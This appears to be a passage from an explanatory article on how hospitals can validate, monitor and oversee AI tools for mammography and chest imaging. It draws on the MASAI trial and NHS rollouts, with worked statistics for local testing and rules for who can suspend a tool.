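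The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to search harder when they knew cancer was likely and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare. The scores separated the two situations well. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, about one in 14 mammograms with a score of 10 showed cancer, compared with about one in 5,000 of those scoring 1 to 7.

Lång and colleagues describe the radiologists' experience and instructions in detail but mention no AI training, so it is unclear whether the radiologists received any. If they needed only brief preparation, the trial would be evidence against requiring long AI courses. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read mammograms that no second radiologist would check.

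The trial provides no evidence that every experienced breast radiologist needs a long course, but it doesn't show that training is unnecessary either. It did not compare readers with different preparation, and the results might not hold for junior or general radiologists. Strict reading rules and close monitoring may also have partly substituted for training.

The trial's setting was also much simpler than the NHS programme, with one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI tool. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Healio's *Q&A* (2025) that digital image archives make an AI tool easy to adopt, but her own service had not yet introduced AI into routine screening. The UK is preparing its own trial, EDITH. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

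### Checking the maker's figures on local patients

A hospital can start checking a manufacturer's accuracy figures by running the tool on old scans with known diagnoses. The Swedish department did this before introducing its tool, and a radiologist there recalled that the test used between a hundred and a thousand cases.

A hundred scans may be too few to test a tool. If 5% of them show a clot, the tool has only five clots to find. Even if it finds all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, calculated with Wilson's formula, starts at about 57%. A better test uses a set number of diseased cases and a separate set of healthy ones. The diseased cases should include some that radiologists missed at first, since otherwise the test can't show whether the tool catches what radiologists miss.

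Suppose a maker reports 90% sensitivity for a mammography tool, and the hospital tests it on 50 local cancers. The tool should find about 45. If it finds only 40, the hospital can calculate how often a result this poor, or worse, would occur by chance if the true sensitivity were 90%:

P(40 or fewer found) = sum, for *k* from 0 to 40, of C(50, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(50 − *k*) ≈ 0.025

C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cancers out of 50. A probability of about 2.5% is low enough to call for an investigation, but it does not mean there is a 97.5% chance that the tool is faulty.

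Finding more than 40 of the 50 cancers would not prove that the tool is performing as promised, either. If its true sensitivity at this hospital were 80%, it would still find that many about 44% of the time, and the hospital would miss the problem. With 200 cancers and an alarm set at 170 or fewer found, the hospital would detect the same drop about 97% of the time.

The investigation should begin with the ten missed cancers. If eight came from the same scanner, the cause may be that scanner's images. If the tool scored most of them just below the threshold, the hospital may need to lower it. Staff should also check that they tested the same version as the maker, and that their test set did not contain an unusual number of very small tumours. Readers should not rely on the tool until someone has explained the result.

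The next step is a period in shadow mode, which some NHS trusts used to find faults in how information moved between systems. Hospitals can also use it to learn how many scans the tool will flag. In MASAI, each of the tool's scores was meant to cover about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% of the women in the AI group received a 10. A hospital that planned its staffing around the expected tenth would have set aside too much time for second readings.

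### What to watch once the tool is live

A hospital can detect some warning signs within days, without knowing patients' diagnoses, by counting how many scans from each scanner the tool receives, fails to process and flags. In the MASAI trial, the tool returned no score for 0.8% of women, and radiologists read their mammograms in the standard way.

Suppose a tool normally flags 80 of the 1,000 scans it analyses each week. Chance alone would rarely push that number below 54 or above 106, so a week with 40 flags needs an explanation. A steady number of flags can still hide a problem, because the tool may be missing more disease while raising more false alarms.

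Hospitals need the final diagnoses to know how often a tool raises false alarms or misses disease. False alarms are fairly easy to find, since patients with flagged scans usually have more tests. Missed disease takes longer to find because it may emerge months later at another hospital. The MASAI researchers matched their patients with the regional cancer registry and, because the registry lagged, also checked the records of every woman they had recalled. Few hospitals have the support to do this kind of follow-up. Seven of the NHS networks struggled to supply even the basic figures that the programme required, often because the information was spread across several systems.

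Cases where the reader and the tool disagree are especially informative, but Ramsay and colleagues note that such cases are hard to capture during routine work. A department could make this easier by having the reporting software prompt readers to record whether they agree with the AI.

Hospitals also need figures from before they introduced the tool. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) reports that radiologists using the chest tools analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may not cover the same kinds of scan. Ramsay and colleagues also found that some networks had started to reduce their backlogs through other changes before they switched on the AI, so hospitals that make a simple before-and-after comparison could credit the tool with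 improvements it didn't cause.

Hospitals should test a tool locally again after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography tool. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Threshold changes matter too. NHS networks expected to adjust their thresholds in the early months to limit extra CT scans, and anyone who didn't know the date of the change could mistake the drop in flags for a fault.

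### Who keeps the record, and who can stop the tool

One named person should keep the tool's record, with a deputy for absences. The manager of the image archive is a sensible choice because they usually hear first about new scanners and software updates. The record should list every version, threshold and scanner change with its date, local test results and an incident log. Each incident entry should include the reader's original report, the final diagnosis, who investigated and what the hospital changed. In England, the clinical safety officer can use these entries to update the hazard log.

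Someone else can keep the record, but a lead radiologist should judge whether the tool is safe by reviewing the figures, perhaps monthly, against limits set before it went live. The MASAI researchers had such limits. They monitored the overall recall rate to make sure it did not fall below its pre-trial level, and they could have halted the trial if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five.

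A hospital should not always switch a tool off when it crosses a limit. If the hospital repeated the 50-cancer test every month with new cases, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in a year by chance alone. But if a fault appears suddenly, the radiologist in charge of the shift should be able to suspend the tool immediately, at any hour, without asking the maker or waiting for a committee. The tool can stay off until the lead radiologist and the safety officer agree that the problem is solved.

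That authority is of little use if the department can't cope without the tool. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists carried out 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the slightly larger standard group. A screening service staffed for the lower number would have to do almost 80% more readings as soon as it switched the AI off. Before relying on the tool, the hospital should decide who would do the extra readings, or which patients would wait.
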